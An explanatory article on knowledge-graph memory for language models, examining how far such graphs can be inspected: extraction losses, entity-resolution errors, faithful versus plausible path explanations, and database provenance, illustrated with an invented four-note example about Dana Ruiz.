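# Knowledge-graph memory for language models and how far it can be inspected

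## What is a graph memory, and what would make it interpretable?

A graph memory is a store of facts that a language model system reads, and often writes, while it answers questions or carries out tasks. Each fact is a short statement that connects named things, such as a person and her employer. Other kinds of memory keep passages of text or change the model itself. Developers and researchers often describe graph memories as interpretable because a person can read the statements one by one. But "interpretable" can mean several things, and a system can be interpretable in only some of these senses.

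### Weights and retrieval

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training sets the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, so that these predictions fit a very large body of text. The knowledge a model can state without outside help comes from its weights, and researchers call it parametric knowledge. It stops at the date of the training data and does not include a company's private notes. Nobody can look up a fact in the weights as they would in a file. *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory mechanisms by Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), describes memory inside the model as "harder to inspect and edit" and rates its support for audits and deletion as the weakest among the families of mechanisms it compares.

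Retrieval-augmented generation, introduced in 2020, leaves the model's weights unchanged. A search component finds passages relevant to the user's question in a collection of documents and copies them into the model's input next to the question. Anyone can read those passages, and an operator can update the collection without retraining the model. But an answer may come from the passages, from knowledge stored in the weights, or from both, and its wording may not show which.

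Searching a fixed set of documents only involves finding things, but memory, as Han and colleagues use the term, also involves deciding what to store, when to update it, how to settle conflicts and what to delete. These decisions matter to anyone who wants to check an answer later, because each can change what the system will find.

### Triples, knowledge graphs and graph memory

The unit of a graph memory is the triple: a statement of the form subject, relation, object, such as (Orrin Labs, based in, Lyon). A knowledge graph is a set of triples. With *E* for the set of entities and *R* for the set of relations, *Explore-on-Graph* (2026) gives the standard definition:

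*G* = {(*s*, *r*, *o*) | *s*, *o* ∈ *E*, *r* ∈ *R*}

A set of triples forms a network in which each entity is a node and each triple is a labelled arrow from subject to object. Two triples that share an entity join into a path. A path of *n* steps, or hops, starts at entity *e*₀ and follows relations *r*₁ to *rₙ* to reach *eₙ*, and each step must be a triple in the graph.

The main reason to use a graph is that its paths connect facts. The facts that answer a question are often in separate documents, and *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (2026), another survey, notes that a model may receive all of them and still lack an explicit mechanism for chaining them. A graph already chains them through shared nodes. A system can retrieve a connected part of the graph that is relevant to the question, called a subgraph, and give it to the model. This kind of retrieval-augmented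 generation is commonly called GraphRAG.

A graph memory is a knowledge graph that a language model system reads from or writes to when it answers or acts. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-based Agent Memory*, define four basic operations: write, read, update and delete. Reading takes a query *q* and a memory *M* and returns a subset of *M*. They use "graph" more broadly than most. Nodes can be events or observations, and a plain list of messages counts as a degenerate graph in which each message points to the next. By that definition, almost any memory is a graph memory. The claims about interpretability depend on a narrower kind of graph, made of entities with names and relations with labels that a person can understand.

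### Three origins

Triples can come from people, from documents or from the system's own activity, and an auditor has different things to check in each case.

Wikidata, the public knowledge base that volunteers and their software maintain, is the best-known curated graph. A person chose to add each statement or wrote the program that added it, and editors can attach references. Companies also keep curated graphs. In *Context graphs*, an article from the database company Neo4j, Webber says that both experts and algorithms produce them and that they change slowly, and he gives molecular interactions as one example.

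Most organisations have documents but no such graph, so they extract one by having a language model read the text and output triples. Verma, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *KGCaRe* and tested it partly on questions about British public policy documents. The system prompts the model several times for each text, first for entities and relations, then for conditions, exceptions and alternatives, which are common in policy documents. It then prompts the model to complete the set by deriving new triples from the ones already found. In their example, a guardian needs consent from the parents, the parents can delegate consent to the Court of Protection, and the derived triple is (Guardian, can delegate consent to, Court of Protection). This triple does not follow from the other two, and it can enter the graph even if no document states it.

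The remaining source of triples is the agent, a language model system that takes actions over many steps. Some agents write triples about their work as they go. Yang and colleagues call this "experience memory", as distinct from pre-loaded knowledge. It records conversations, actions and their results, such as a customer's request for a vegetarian lasagne or a trade that lost money. Webber wants agents to store their decisions as well, with the reasons and the tools involved. An agent's graph is the hardest kind to audit. An auditor can check an extracted triple against its source document, but may have only the agent's own output as evidence for the reasons it recorded.

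Real systems mix the three. An agent might start from a curated list of companies, then add triples from the documents it reads and from its conversations, all in one graph.

### Four notes and one question

A small invented case will serve to keep the parts apart. The whole source material consists of four notes from one year:

- N1, 3 March: Dana Ruiz joined Orrin Labs today.
- N2, 10 March: Orrin Labs is based in Lyon.
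- N3, 2 April: Orrin Labs, which has its headquarters in Lyon.
- N4, 20 September: D. Ruiz moved to Velt, of Turin, on 1 September.

In October someone asks: "In which city does Dana Ruiz work?"

A person who reads all four notes will probably answer Turin, though none of the notes states Dana Ruiz's city. The reader has to assume that D. Ruiz is Dana Ruiz, that "of Turin" means Velt has its offices there, and that she works in those offices.

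An extractor might turn the notes into four distinct triples: (Dana Ruiz, works at, Orrin Labs), (Orrin Labs, based in, Lyon), (D. Ruiz, works at, Velt) and (Velt, based in, Turin). N2 and N3 yield the same triple, so the graph stores it once, supported by both notes. Following the arrows from the Dana Ruiz node leads to Orrin Labs and then to Lyon. This path is easy to read and each step matches a note, but it has been out of date since 1 September.

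### The chain from note to answer

An auditor who wants to find out how a system arrived at "Lyon" has to check every stage at which something could have gone wrong. Here, a system is auditable if it keeps records that let a third party do this afterwards.

| Link | What happens in the example | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Somebody writes N1 to N4 | Are the notes true, and are any missing? |
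| Extraction | A model turns each note into triples | Do the triples mean what the notes mean, and did the dates survive? |
| Graph | The system stores the triples and decides whether "D. Ruiz" and "Dana Ruiz" share a node | Which names did it merge, and what did the graph contain on the day of the question? |
| Retrieval | The system picks a subgraph for the question | Why these triples and not the ones about Velt? |
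| Model input | The triples reach the model, as words or as vectors | What exactly did the model receive, and what came with it? |
| Answer | The model writes "Lyon" or "Turin" | Did the answer come from those triples? |

Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two names refer to the same thing. In the example, if the two Ruiz nodes stay separate, no path runs from Dana Ruiz to Turin, even though the graph contains every fact needed to answer the question.

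The input link deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because the graph is often only part of what the model receives. *GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) reports that KAG, a system that first tries to answer from a subgraph, did so for 33%, 34% and 18% of the questions in three standard test sets. When it could not, it added text retrieval. Agents that explore a graph before they answer pose a similar problem. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) points out that such an agent may visit many entities and cite few, and that the uncited ones may also influence the answer.

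Not every system has all six links in this form. El Amrani and Galárraga remove the language model from the last step. In their system, a model translates the question into SPARQL, a query language for graphs, and the database runs the query and returns the answer. The query therefore specifies how the answer was produced. They chose this design because, in the more common one, a retrieved path may show what evidence the model had without specifying how the model got from that evidence to its answer. Errors are still possible because a model extracts the triples and writes the query, but a person can read both.

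### Four claims in one word

When someone calls a graph memory interpretable, they may be claiming any of the following.

1. The store is readable. A person can open the graph and find (Orrin Labs, based in, Lyon).
2. Its statements are traceable. From that triple the person can get back to N2 and N3.
3. Retrieval has an explanation. A record shows how the system came to fetch the triples about Orrin Labs and leave those about Velt.
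4. The answer depended on what the system retrieved. The model wrote "Lyon" because of those triples.

Writers use all of these meanings, mostly without saying which one they intend. When Han and colleagues write that memory outside the weights is "usually interpretable", they are comparing where systems store things, so the claim is about readability. The software project TrustGraph promises "a complete audit trail from answer to source" in its documentation. The trail links an answer to the graph edges that the system selected, and those edges to the document they came from. That would cover tracing and a good part of retrieval, but not whether a selected edge affected the answer. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) presents an agent that moves through its memory graph by calling tools, and argues that this explicit interface keeps memory access "interpretable and controllable".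 A log of tool calls does show the agent's path, but not why the language model chose to extend or abandon a path.

Machine learning papers were calling models interpretable without defining the term before graph memories existed. Lipton (2016) complained about this in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* and concluded that the word stood for several distinct ideas, which he grouped under transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency is about how a model works. Post-hoc explanation is about what else one can learn from the model after it has made a prediction, for instance from a written justification or a map of the influential parts of an image.

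Lipton describes three forms of transparency, which vary in strictness. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure, for example when there is a proof that it will settle on a single solution.

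As inputs, triples do well on decomposability, because each one means something by itself. They do much worse on simulatability once there are many of them. Lipton argued that decision trees and rule lists are not intrinsically interpretable, because no one can follow a deep enough tree or a long enough list, and the same applies to a graph with millions of triples. Both properties also belong to the store, so they do not make the neural network that reads the triples any less opaque.

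One point in Lipton's paper favors graphs. In discussing a proposed right to contest automated decisions, he argued that a useful explanation would have to rest on falsifiable propositions and give people a natural way to dispute them. A graph entry such as (Orrin Labs, based in, Lyon) is a falsifiable proposition. An employee of Orrin Labs can say that it is wrong and somebody can delete it, which few other components of a language model system allow.

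Dependence is the hardest of the four claims to establish. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws the relevant distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the process that produced the output. It can be one without being the other. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be how the model reasoned. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with one that looks like nonsense.

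A path can be a very plausible explanation, as the one from Dana Ruiz to Lyon is, without having affected the answer. Suppose the system also pasted N3 into the model's input as text, and the model picked out the only city named there. The answer and the path on the screen would be the same, but the path would not have contributed to the answer. An answer can also depend heavily on stored facts that no person can read, as when a system feeds them to the model as vectors.

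Several of the practical rules that Jacovi and Goldberg draw from their distinction apply to graph memory. A claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" needs to be verified. Attention weights, the numbers that govern how much a model draws on each part of its input, were once considered inherently interpretable, until several studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. People's ratings of explanations cannot establish faithfulness, because a rater who does not know how the model reached its output can only judge whether the explanation sounds right. Improvement in users' decisions is also weak evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights reflect nothing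 about the model's reasoning. A graph system that displayed tidy paths for right answers and messy ones for wrong answers would improve users' decisions in the same way.

How to measure faithfulness is less settled. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind existing tests. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Testers rely on this third assumption when they erase a supposedly important part of the input to see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse it, and it fits graphs poorly. For example, (Dana Ruiz, works at, Orrin Labs) and (Orrin Labs, based in, Lyon) link Ruiz to a city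 only in combination, so neither has an independent contribution to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg also expected no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation leaves something out. They called for measuring faithfulness by degree, to judge whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular task or kind of input.

### The claim to test

Current papers claim that a path through the graph explains the answer. Hernandez, Garcia and colleagues (2026) write in *Theseus in the Graph* that "the resulting path itself becomes part of the explanation". Verma and colleagues write that KGCaRe can explain an answer "by showing the paths in the KG [knowledge graph] that lead to that answer". They make nearly the same claim about different kinds of system.

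In the setting of Hernandez and colleagues, an agent starts at an entity from the question and chooses one outgoing edge at a time, up to a fixed number of steps. The entity where it stops is its answer, so an agent that walks from Dana Ruiz to Orrin Labs to Lyon has answered "Lyon". The path is therefore faithful by construction as a record of the steps, but it doesn't show why the trained network scored one edge above another at each node. Hernandez and colleagues also count the edits needed to turn the agent's path into a reference path. This is a good check on whether the agent took the expected route, but it doesn't test faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, since they warn that comparison with human-provided labels measures what people think a model should do.

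KGCaRe searches the graph in rounds. In each round, a language model prunes the triples and then judges whether it has enough information to answer. When the search ends, the model writes the answer from the collected triples and from passages found by an ordinary text search. According to *XGRAG* (2026), the graph in such designs makes retrieval more transparent, but the reasoning that follows remains a "black-box".

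The worked example in the KGCaRe paper illustrates this, probably unintentionally. A woman whose husband died at work asks whether she can get a bereavement payment. After the first round of search, the model rates the retrieved triples as insufficient, and it does so again after the second round adds more. The third round finds nothing new, and because three rounds is the limit, the system answers anyway that she can, provided she is under pension age and lives in the United Kingdom. The displayed explanation consists of the triples used to reach this answer, which are the same triples the model had just rated as insufficient. The rating may have been too strict, or the missing information may have come from the text passages or from the model's weights. The displayed path is consistent with all three possibilities.

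The test scores give some reason to suspect that the text passages account for much of KGCaRe's accuracy. On the policy questions, with GPT-4o as the model, Verma and colleagues report an average F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer, out of 100) of 34.72 with no retrieval, 62.26 with ordinary text retrieval and 67.55 with KGCaRe. Think-on-Graph, an older method that gives the model only a graph, scored 20.40, lower than the model on its own. Think-on-Graph uses a different search method, so its score doesn't isolate what KGCaRe's triples contribute. Still, text retrieval alone, which provides no graph path to inspect, came within about five points of the full system.

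## What is lost or added when text becomes a graph?

The paths that Verma and colleagues display as explanations consist of policy text that a language model has rewritten as triples. Readers can't see errors in the rewriting unless they go back to the policy documents. Four well-known systems build their graphs from text rewritten by a language model, for different purposes.

Microsoft's GraphRAG, which shares its name with the general approach, is meant for questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are. It extracts a graph and then writes summaries of groups of nodes (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, *From Local to Global*, 2024). *LightRAG* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheaper system. According to *PathRAG* (2025), a paper on a competing method, LightRAG takes its way of building the graph from Microsoft's system. *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues,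 2024) describes a system that uses its graph as an index for finding passages. *AriGraph* (2025) describes the memory of an agent that plays text-based games and records what it observes.

| | Microsoft GraphRAG | LightRAG | HippoRAG | AriGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads at a time | A chunk of a document | A chunk of a document | A passage | One observation from the game |
| What an edge carries | A description and a strength score | Keywords and a description | A relation phrase | A relation phrase |
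| What the system stores besides | Summaries of groups of nodes | A profile of each entity and relation, with chunk identifiers | Extra edges between similar names, and counts of each phrase per passage | The whole observation, linked to its triples |

### Splitting the text

Most documents are too long for a model to extract from in one pass, so the system cuts them into chunks. The model then loses anything that depends on a neighbouring chunk. For example, note N1 contains the word "today", which a reader can identify as 3 March only from the date at the top. If the cut separates the two, no extractor can recover the day from either chunk alone.

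Chunk length also affects how much gets into the graph. On a sample from HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Edge and colleagues found that GPT-4 extracted almost twice as many entity references from chunks of 600 tokens (word-like units of text) as from chunks of 2,400. Long chunks are cheaper because they need fewer calls to the model. To use long chunks while missing fewer entities, the system prompts the model for a yes-or-no answer on whether it missed any. If the answer is yes, the system prompts it again with the statement that "MANY entities were missed" and a request for more.

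Edge and colleagues report that prompting the model again for missed entities allows larger chunks without a drop in quality. But a count of entity references doesn't show whether the model first overlooked an added entity or was right to leave it out. Similarly, if no triple in the finished graph connects Dana Ruiz to Turin, a reader cannot tell whether the documents lack the fact or the extractor skipped it.

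### Extracting entities and relations

Microsoft GraphRAG's default prompt contains instructions to extract each entity's name, type and description, then to identify every pair of clearly related entities, with a strength score and an explanation of "why you think" they are related. So the text on an edge is the model's own account of the connection.

In an example from Edge and colleagues, a news item reports that shares in a chipmaker, NeoChip, rose sharply in their first week of trading. Analysts warn that this may not reflect trends for other technology companies going public. The item adds that Quantum Systems acquired NeoChip in 2016. The model is supposed to extract from this that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip "from 2016 until NeoChip became publicly traded". That could be false, because the item gives no end date for the ownership and a parent company can list a subsidiary on the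 stock exchange while keeping most of the shares. The output also omits the analysts' warning, both from the descriptions and from the separate list of factual claims that the system can extract.

Edge and colleagues call extraction a form of abstractive summarization and note that the resulting relationships and claims may not be explicit in the text. A reader can't tell from a stored graph edge whether the text states that relationship explicitly.

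The default prompt also contains a sample for the model to imitate, about a meeting of the US Federal Reserve. In the sample text, investors expect interest rates to stay the same, but the sample output omits both the investors and their expectation. The output keeps the days of the meeting, "Tuesday and Wednesday", but without a date they mean little in a graph built from years of news.

In LightRAG's own illustration, a sentence about cardiologists who "assess symptoms to identify potential heart issues" becomes the relationship that cardiologists diagnose heart disease. This drops the hedge "potential" and changes the verb to "diagnose". The extracted relationship is true of cardiologists in general, but it is stronger than the original sentence.

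A bare triple has no place for a qualification, so very different sentences can end up looking the same. Suppose N4 had been worded differently and a careless extractor had still produced (D. Ruiz, works at, Velt):

| If N4 had read | What the triple leaves out |
|---|---|
| D. Ruiz may have moved to Velt | The doubt |
| D. Ruiz will move to Velt if the visa arrives | The condition |
| D. Ruiz worked at Velt until 2019 | The time |
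| A former colleague says D. Ruiz moved to Velt | The speaker |
| D. Ruiz turned down a job at Velt | The negation |

A good extractor would avoid some of these mistakes. But someone who has only the triple can't tell which sentence it came from, so they can't tell whether the extractor was good.

Descriptions on edges help preserve details from the text. In LightRAG's example graph, the edge between beekeepers and bees has a description saying that beekeepers manage bees but do not develop individual relationships with them, because they spend too little time at each hive. The description keeps both the negation and the reason, but readers must open it to see them, since the edge looks like any other in a drawing of the graph.

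Microsoft GraphRAG's prompts for writing answers tell the model to preserve modal verbs such as "may" and "will". Its extraction prompt has no such instruction, and if the extractor drops a "may", the model cannot preserve it when writing an answer.

An answer can still include details that the graph loses if the system also retrieves the original text. HippoRAG uses its triples to rank passages, then gives the passages to the answering model. AriGraph keeps each observation whole and can retrieve it alongside the triples. LightRAG also retrieves excerpts of the original text. These designs are better for accuracy, but the model may base its answer on a date or a hedge that no triple contains.

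### Naming the relations

HippoRAG prompts a model first for the named entities in a passage and then for triples that use them, with no fixed list of relations, so the graph ends up with a great many relation names. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to extract 107,448 distinct triples from 11,656 passages of MuSiQue, a test set of questions that each need facts from several passages. They also count 21,714 "unique edges", which are presumably distinct relation phrases, since 21,714 links would be too few to connect the graph's 91,729 nodes. If so, there is about one distinct relation phrase for every five triples.

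A person can read each phrase, but the phrases are hard to query. To list everyone employed at Velt, someone would have to search for "works at", "joined", "moved to", "was hired by" and any other wording the model used.

Standardising the names can also change their meaning. N1 records an event, that Dana Ruiz joined Orrin Labs, but the triple (Dana Ruiz, works at, Orrin Labs) records a state with no end date. By October she no longer works there, so the triple is false, although it is still true that she joined. The extractor reasonably inferred in March that she worked there, but nothing in the triple marks this as an inference. El Amrani and Galárraga describe a similar step as a normal part of extraction. Their model produces the relation "nationality" from a sentence that calls someone a Lebanese film director, although the sentence does not contain that word.

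LightRAG also attaches several search keywords to each relation, including broader themes that the model derives from the connected entities. For example, a relation between honey bees and industrial agriculture gets the keyword "Agriculture". The keywords make the relation easier to find, but they are the model's classification of the text.

### One person with two nodes, two people with one

In the four notes, most of the damage comes from one name written two ways. If "Dana Ruiz" and "D. Ruiz" become separate nodes, the graph splits in two, with one part ending in Lyon and the other in Turin, and a system that starts at "Dana Ruiz" still answers "Lyon" in October. An auditor who compares each triple on that path with its note will find that they all match, because the error is a missing connection between the two nodes.

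The version of Microsoft GraphRAG that Edge and colleagues tested would make this mistake, because it merges only names that match character for character. They consider the system generally resilient to duplicates, since duplicate nodes tend to end up in the same group when the system clusters the graph for summarising. That works when the duplicates share neighbours, but the two Ruiz nodes share none, and clustering can't group them because no link joins the Lyon piece to the Turin piece. Duplicates are therefore hard to group when someone has changed employer and city, which is also when the connection matters most.

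The system makes things slightly worse by weighting each edge by the number of times it extracted that relationship. The edge between Orrin Labs and Lyon gets a weight of two, from N2 and N3, while the edge between Velt and Turin gets one. The weight does not show whether N3 was independent of N2 or copied from it, and an older fact has had more time to be repeated.

LightRAG has the same weakness because it uses only an entity's name as its key and merges entities from different chunks when their names are identical. *XGRAG* gives the example of "Dr. Watson" and "Watson", which remain two nodes however similar their descriptions are. Whatever one chapter reveals about "Dr. Watson" is then missing from the "Watson" node. When new documents arrive, LightRAG extracts a graph from them and takes its union with the old one, which does not connect the nodes whose names differ.

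In AriGraph, a split name can also prevent a correction. After each observation, the agent looks up the existing triples attached to the objects it has just extracted, compares them with the new triples and removes any outdated ones. If the agent extracted "D. Ruiz", "Velt" and "Turin" from N4, it would find no earlier triples under those names. It would never compare N4 with (Dana Ruiz, works at, Orrin Labs), and the outdated triple would stay.

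HippoRAG is more cautious and keeps similar names as separate nodes joined by an edge. A text encoder turns each name into a vector, and the system adds an edge when the cosine similarity of two vectors (a measure of how closely they point in the same direction) exceeds 0.8. If the two Ruiz names passed this threshold, a path would lead from Dana Ruiz to Turin, and the path to Lyon would remain. This makes the graph easier to inspect, because a reader can still see that the match between the two names is a guess.

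There are a lot of these guesses, though. In all three graphs that Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues built, similarity edges outnumber extracted triples whichever encoder they used, so much of what a person would see in these graphs comes from the encoder and not from any sentence. Changing the encoder also changes the number of similarity edges, even when the passages and triples stay the same. Switching from Contriever to ColBERTv2 raised the number from 145,990 to 191,636 in the MuSiQue graph, which has 107,448 triples. The same switch cut it from 146,020 to 82,526 on another test set, 2WikiMultiHopQA.

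*XGRAG* merges similar names outright. It works on the subgraph that LightRAG has already retrieved for a question. Two entities count as similar if they have the same type and their name vectors are close enough. The system then collects chains of similar entities into clusters and keeps the best-connected node of each cluster as its representative. If φ(*u*) is the representative of entity *u* and *l* is the label of a relation, the new set of edges is

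*E*′ = {(φ(*u*), *l*, φ(*v*)) | (*u*, *l*, *v*) ∈ *E* and φ(*u*) ≠ φ(*v*)}

Merging duplicate nodes moves each edge to the representatives of its two ends and removes edges that would then connect a node to itself. On "Goldilocks and the Three Bears", merging raised the F1 score of the system's explanations from 0.41 to 0.71. F1 here measures how well the graph components that the system flags as important agree with those most similar in meaning to the answer. This large gain on one story shows that scattered duplicates interfere with explanations, but not how many of the merges were right.

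Because clusters form through chains, the procedure can wrongly merge two people even if their names are not similar enough to match directly. If Ann Lee matches Anna Lee, and Anna Lee matches Anna Leeds, then Ann Lee and Anna Leeds become one person. The condition φ(*u*) ≠ φ(*v*) can also delete evidence against a merge. Suppose a fifth note said that Dana Ruiz is the sister of D. Ruiz. If the system merged the two, the triple (Dana Ruiz, sister of, D. Ruiz) would become a link from a node to itself, and the system would remove it.

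The four notes could lead a system to merge two different people. Suppose the D. Ruiz in N4 is David, and Dana still works in Lyon. A system that merges the names would give Dana a job at Velt and could wrongly answer "Turin". If D. Ruiz were Dana, the same merge would correct the answer, and the notes don't settle which person it is. A human reader might hesitate at the initial. The merged graph shows Dana with two employers, each supported by a note, and the initial is lost unless the system keeps a list of the names it combined.

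Exact matching does not prevent this kind of error either. If N1 had also contained "D. Ruiz", Microsoft GraphRAG would have put Dana and David on one node because the strings would match.

In the finished graph, a wrong merge is harder to find than a missed one. If a merge was missed, a person who searches for "Ruiz" will see two nodes and may wonder whether they refer to the same entity. A wrong merge leaves a single node that looks normal, and separating it again requires knowing which name each triple originally came with.

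### Merged descriptions and community summaries

When several chunks contribute to a node, the system has several descriptions of it. Microsoft GraphRAG has a model condense them into one, and LightRAG has a model write a paragraph summarising the relevant snippets. For a merged Ruiz node, such a paragraph could easily say that Dana Ruiz left Orrin Labs to join Velt. That claim is a natural way to combine N1 and N4, but it appears in neither note. A reader could use LightRAG's chunk identifiers to find both notes, but the identifiers apply to the whole paragraph and don't show which words came from which note.

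Microsoft GraphRAG goes further and summarises whole regions of the graph. An algorithm called Leiden divides the graph into communities, which are groups of closely linked nodes, and then divides those into smaller ones until it can go no further. To summarise each of the smallest communities, the system gives a language model descriptions of its nodes and edges up to a length limit, starting with the edges whose two ends have the most connections. In a large community, a fact about two entities with few connections may therefore never reach the model. For communities that contain smaller ones, the system uses all the node and edge descriptions if they fit. Otherwise, it replaces some of them with the summaries of the smaller communities.

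The model is prompted to write a report to inform decision-makers, with a title, an overview, five to ten findings and a rating from 0 to 10 of the "impact severity" posed by the entities. It must cite record numbers and leave out anything without supporting evidence.

The sample report in that prompt breaks the rule. Its input is a set of short records about a march, covering the plaza where it takes place, the group organising it (Harmony Assembly), a newspaper reporting on it and a person speaking about it. The sample output states that the plaza's link to the march could lead to "public disorder or conflict". It also calls the group a potential source of threat and rates the severity at 5.0 because of possible unrest. Each finding ends with real record numbers, but no record mentions disorder, conflict or a threat. The speculation may come from the prompt, which requires a severity rating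 even when the records contain nothing severe.

This makes a summary harder to trace than a triple, which makes one claim that a reader can compare with one sentence. The model had six records in view when it wrote a finding about unrest, but a reader who looks them up won't find any single record that states it. The format also makes tracing harder, since the model may cite at most five records for a point and has to write "+more" for the rest.

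Answers are a step further from the source text than the summaries are. For a question about the whole collection, the system has the model answer from batches of summaries in parallel and score each partial answer for helpfulness. It discards those that score zero and combines the rest into a final answer. At this stage, the system also prompts the model to add any relevant general knowledge from its weights.

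People use these summaries because they work well for broad questions. Edge and colleagues compared Microsoft GraphRAG with ordinary text retrieval on 125 questions for each of two collections, one of transcripts and one of news articles, and used a language model as judge. GraphRAG scored between 72 and 79 on comprehensiveness, depending on the level of summary, where 50 would be a tie. It scored only between 50 and 64 against a method that summarises the source text directly, without a graph, so a good part of the advantage seems to come from summarising everything rather than from the graph. The judge also rated diversity, directness and how well an answer helps readers form a judgement. None of these ratings measures whether a summary matches the documents, so a paragraph of plausible speculation about a march could well count as comprehensive.

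### From examples to error rates

The examples show what kinds of error occur. Measuring how often they occur requires writing out the correct triples for a set of passages, deciding what counts as a match, and counting both unsupported and missing triples. Entity resolution requires a separate count of wrong merges and wrong splits.

Some figures from 2026 could be mistaken for such rates. El Amrani and Galárraga built graphs with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and obtained a complete trace from answer to source text for 193 of 200 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 118 of 200 from MuSiQue. A trace can be complete even if the model misread the source text. The model also had the expected answers when it built the graphs, which an ordinary system would not have. The rise from 0.41 to 0.71 in *XGRAG* measures explanations, and its reference answers come from a similarity score, not from people.

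The error rate matters more for a graph than for a list of facts because errors compound along a path. If 95 of every 100 triples were correct and errors were independent, a path of two triples would be entirely correct about 90% of the time and a path of four about 81%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since wrongly merging two entities into one node affects every path through that node.

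### Schemas, quotations and reviewers

One remedy is a fixed schema, a list of the entity types and relations that the extractor may use. In Microsoft GraphRAG, the operator supplies the entity types, but the model describes the relations freely. A full schema would determine whether the extractor writes "joined" or "works at", and it could require a start date for every job, so that a missing date would show up as a blank. These benefits are inferred from the design, not measured. But a schema for companies and their owners would have no place for the analysts' warning about NeoChip. Edge and colleagues prefer to adapt the sample extractions in the prompt to the subject area, which they expect to help in science, medicine and law.

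Han and colleagues suggest storing each fact with its time, source, scope and retrieval conditions. They draw on research on human memory to motivate the design, not to prove that it works. In the example, a date on (Dana Ruiz, works at, Orrin Labs) would show that the triple dates from March, but it would not connect Dana to D. Ruiz.

Another remedy is to make the extractor quote its source. El Amrani and Galárraga require quotations for the parts of each triple, and a program sends the triple back to the model if it can't find them in the passage. This rules out invented quotations but not misread ones. In one case, their model took "Indian", which described a film, as its director's nationality. Quotations don't help with split names either. In another case, the graph contained all the facts needed for a query about someone's father, but under two identifiers, so the query returned nothing.

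Human reviewers can find both kinds of error, as they did in these cases, but the cases don't show how much review would reduce errors in a working system. The time required is easier to estimate. At ten seconds per triple, checking HippoRAG's MuSiQue graph would take about 300 hours, not counting the similarity edges. Checking a random sample of a few hundred triples would take an afternoon and give an error rate for that graph. To find wrong merges, reviewers would need a separate sample of merged nodes with their original names, which the system has to save when it builds the graph.

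## How precisely can a stored fact or an answer be traced to its source?

A reviewer checking a sample of triples needs to know which text to compare each one with. Some graph memories store only the name of the source document, while others store the position of the exact words. A few can also show which triples produced an answer and how they were combined. Database researchers call this provenance, a record of where data came from and what process produced it.

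The table lists five kinds of record, starting with the coarsest link to the source and ending with the derivation of an answer. The example triple is (Orrin Labs, based in, Lyon), and the answer is "Lyon".

| Record | In the example | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Document link | The file that holds all four notes | Whether the file mentions the fact anywhere |
| Passage link | N2 | Whether the passage supports the triple |
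| Exact text span | "Orrin Labs", "is based in" and "Lyon", with their positions in N2 | Which words the extractor took as evidence |
| Extraction record | The model, its version, the prompt and the time | Which other triples could have the same fault |
| Derivation of an answer | The triples about Ruiz's employer and the employer's city | Which triples the answer needs and which it could lose |

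A link to the source document is enough for a one-line note but not for a 300-page report. Linking to exact spans saves the most reading, but someone who looks only at three highlighted phrases may miss an "until 2019" later in the sentence, so it is safer to show the span inside its passage.

Once somebody has found an error, the extraction record helps locate others with the same cause. If one version of a prompt makes the model drop the word "may", an auditor can list every triple that came from that version and check those first. Without the record, the auditor would have to check the whole graph.

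### Where, why and how

Database researchers developed ways to record how query results are derived long before language models were given knowledge graphs. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguished two kinds of provenance for a query result. Where-provenance identifies the places in the source data from which the query copied a value. Why-provenance identifies the source data that influenced whether the value appears in the result. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) added how-provenance, a formula that records how the source data were combined.

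The four notes show the difference. Three extractions matter here:

- t1: (Dana Ruiz, works at, Orrin Labs), from N1
- t2: (Orrin Labs, based in, Lyon), from N2
- t3: (Orrin Labs, based in, Lyon), from N3

A query for Dana Ruiz's city finds a company where she works, then the city where that company is based, and returns "Lyon".

The where-provenance of "Lyon" is the last position in t2 and in t3, since the query copied the word from there. It does not include t1, although the query would have found nothing without t1. Where-provenance therefore shows where to correct a misspelled city, but checking whether Ruiz works at Orrin Labs requires a record that includes t1.

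Why-provenance does include t1. It consists of two sets, {t1, t2} and {t1, t3}, and each is a witness, meaning it is enough to produce the answer. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, contrast this with lineage, an older notion that puts all the contributing data in one set. The lineage of "Lyon" is {t1, t2, t3}, so an auditor who rejects N2 can't tell from it whether the answer still stands. *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (2023) gives a formal example with the same structure, in which lineage reduces two alternatives to a single list of three inputs.

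The how-provenance of "Lyon" is a polynomial:

t1 × (t2 + t3)

Multiplication means that the query used the triples together, and addition means that either one is enough. The formula expands to t1 × t2 + t1 × t3, with one term for each derivation.

The notation looks like arithmetic because people can calculate with it. To see what happens when somebody removes a triple, replace it with 0:

- Without t2: t1 × (0 + t3) = t1 × t3. The answer survives on the strength of N3.
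- Without t1: 0 × (t2 + t3) = 0. The answer falls.

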